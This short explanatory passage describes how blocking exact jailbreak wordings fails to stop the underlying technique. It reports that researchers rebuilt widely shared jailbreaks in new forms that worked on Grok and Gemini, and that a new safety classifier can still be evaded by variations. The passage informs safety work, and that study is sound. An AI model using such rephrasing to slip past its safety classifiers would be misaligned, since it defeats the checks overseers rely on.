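Blocking one jailbreak prompt does not necessarily block the technique behind it. Timm and colleagues expected companies to have blocked the exact wording of widely shared jailbreaks, so they rebuilt the underlying techniques in new forms, many of which worked on Grok and Gemini. Fable 5's new classifier has a 99% block rate against the technique that Amazon reported, but an attacker who knows about the fix can look for a variation that the classifier misses.
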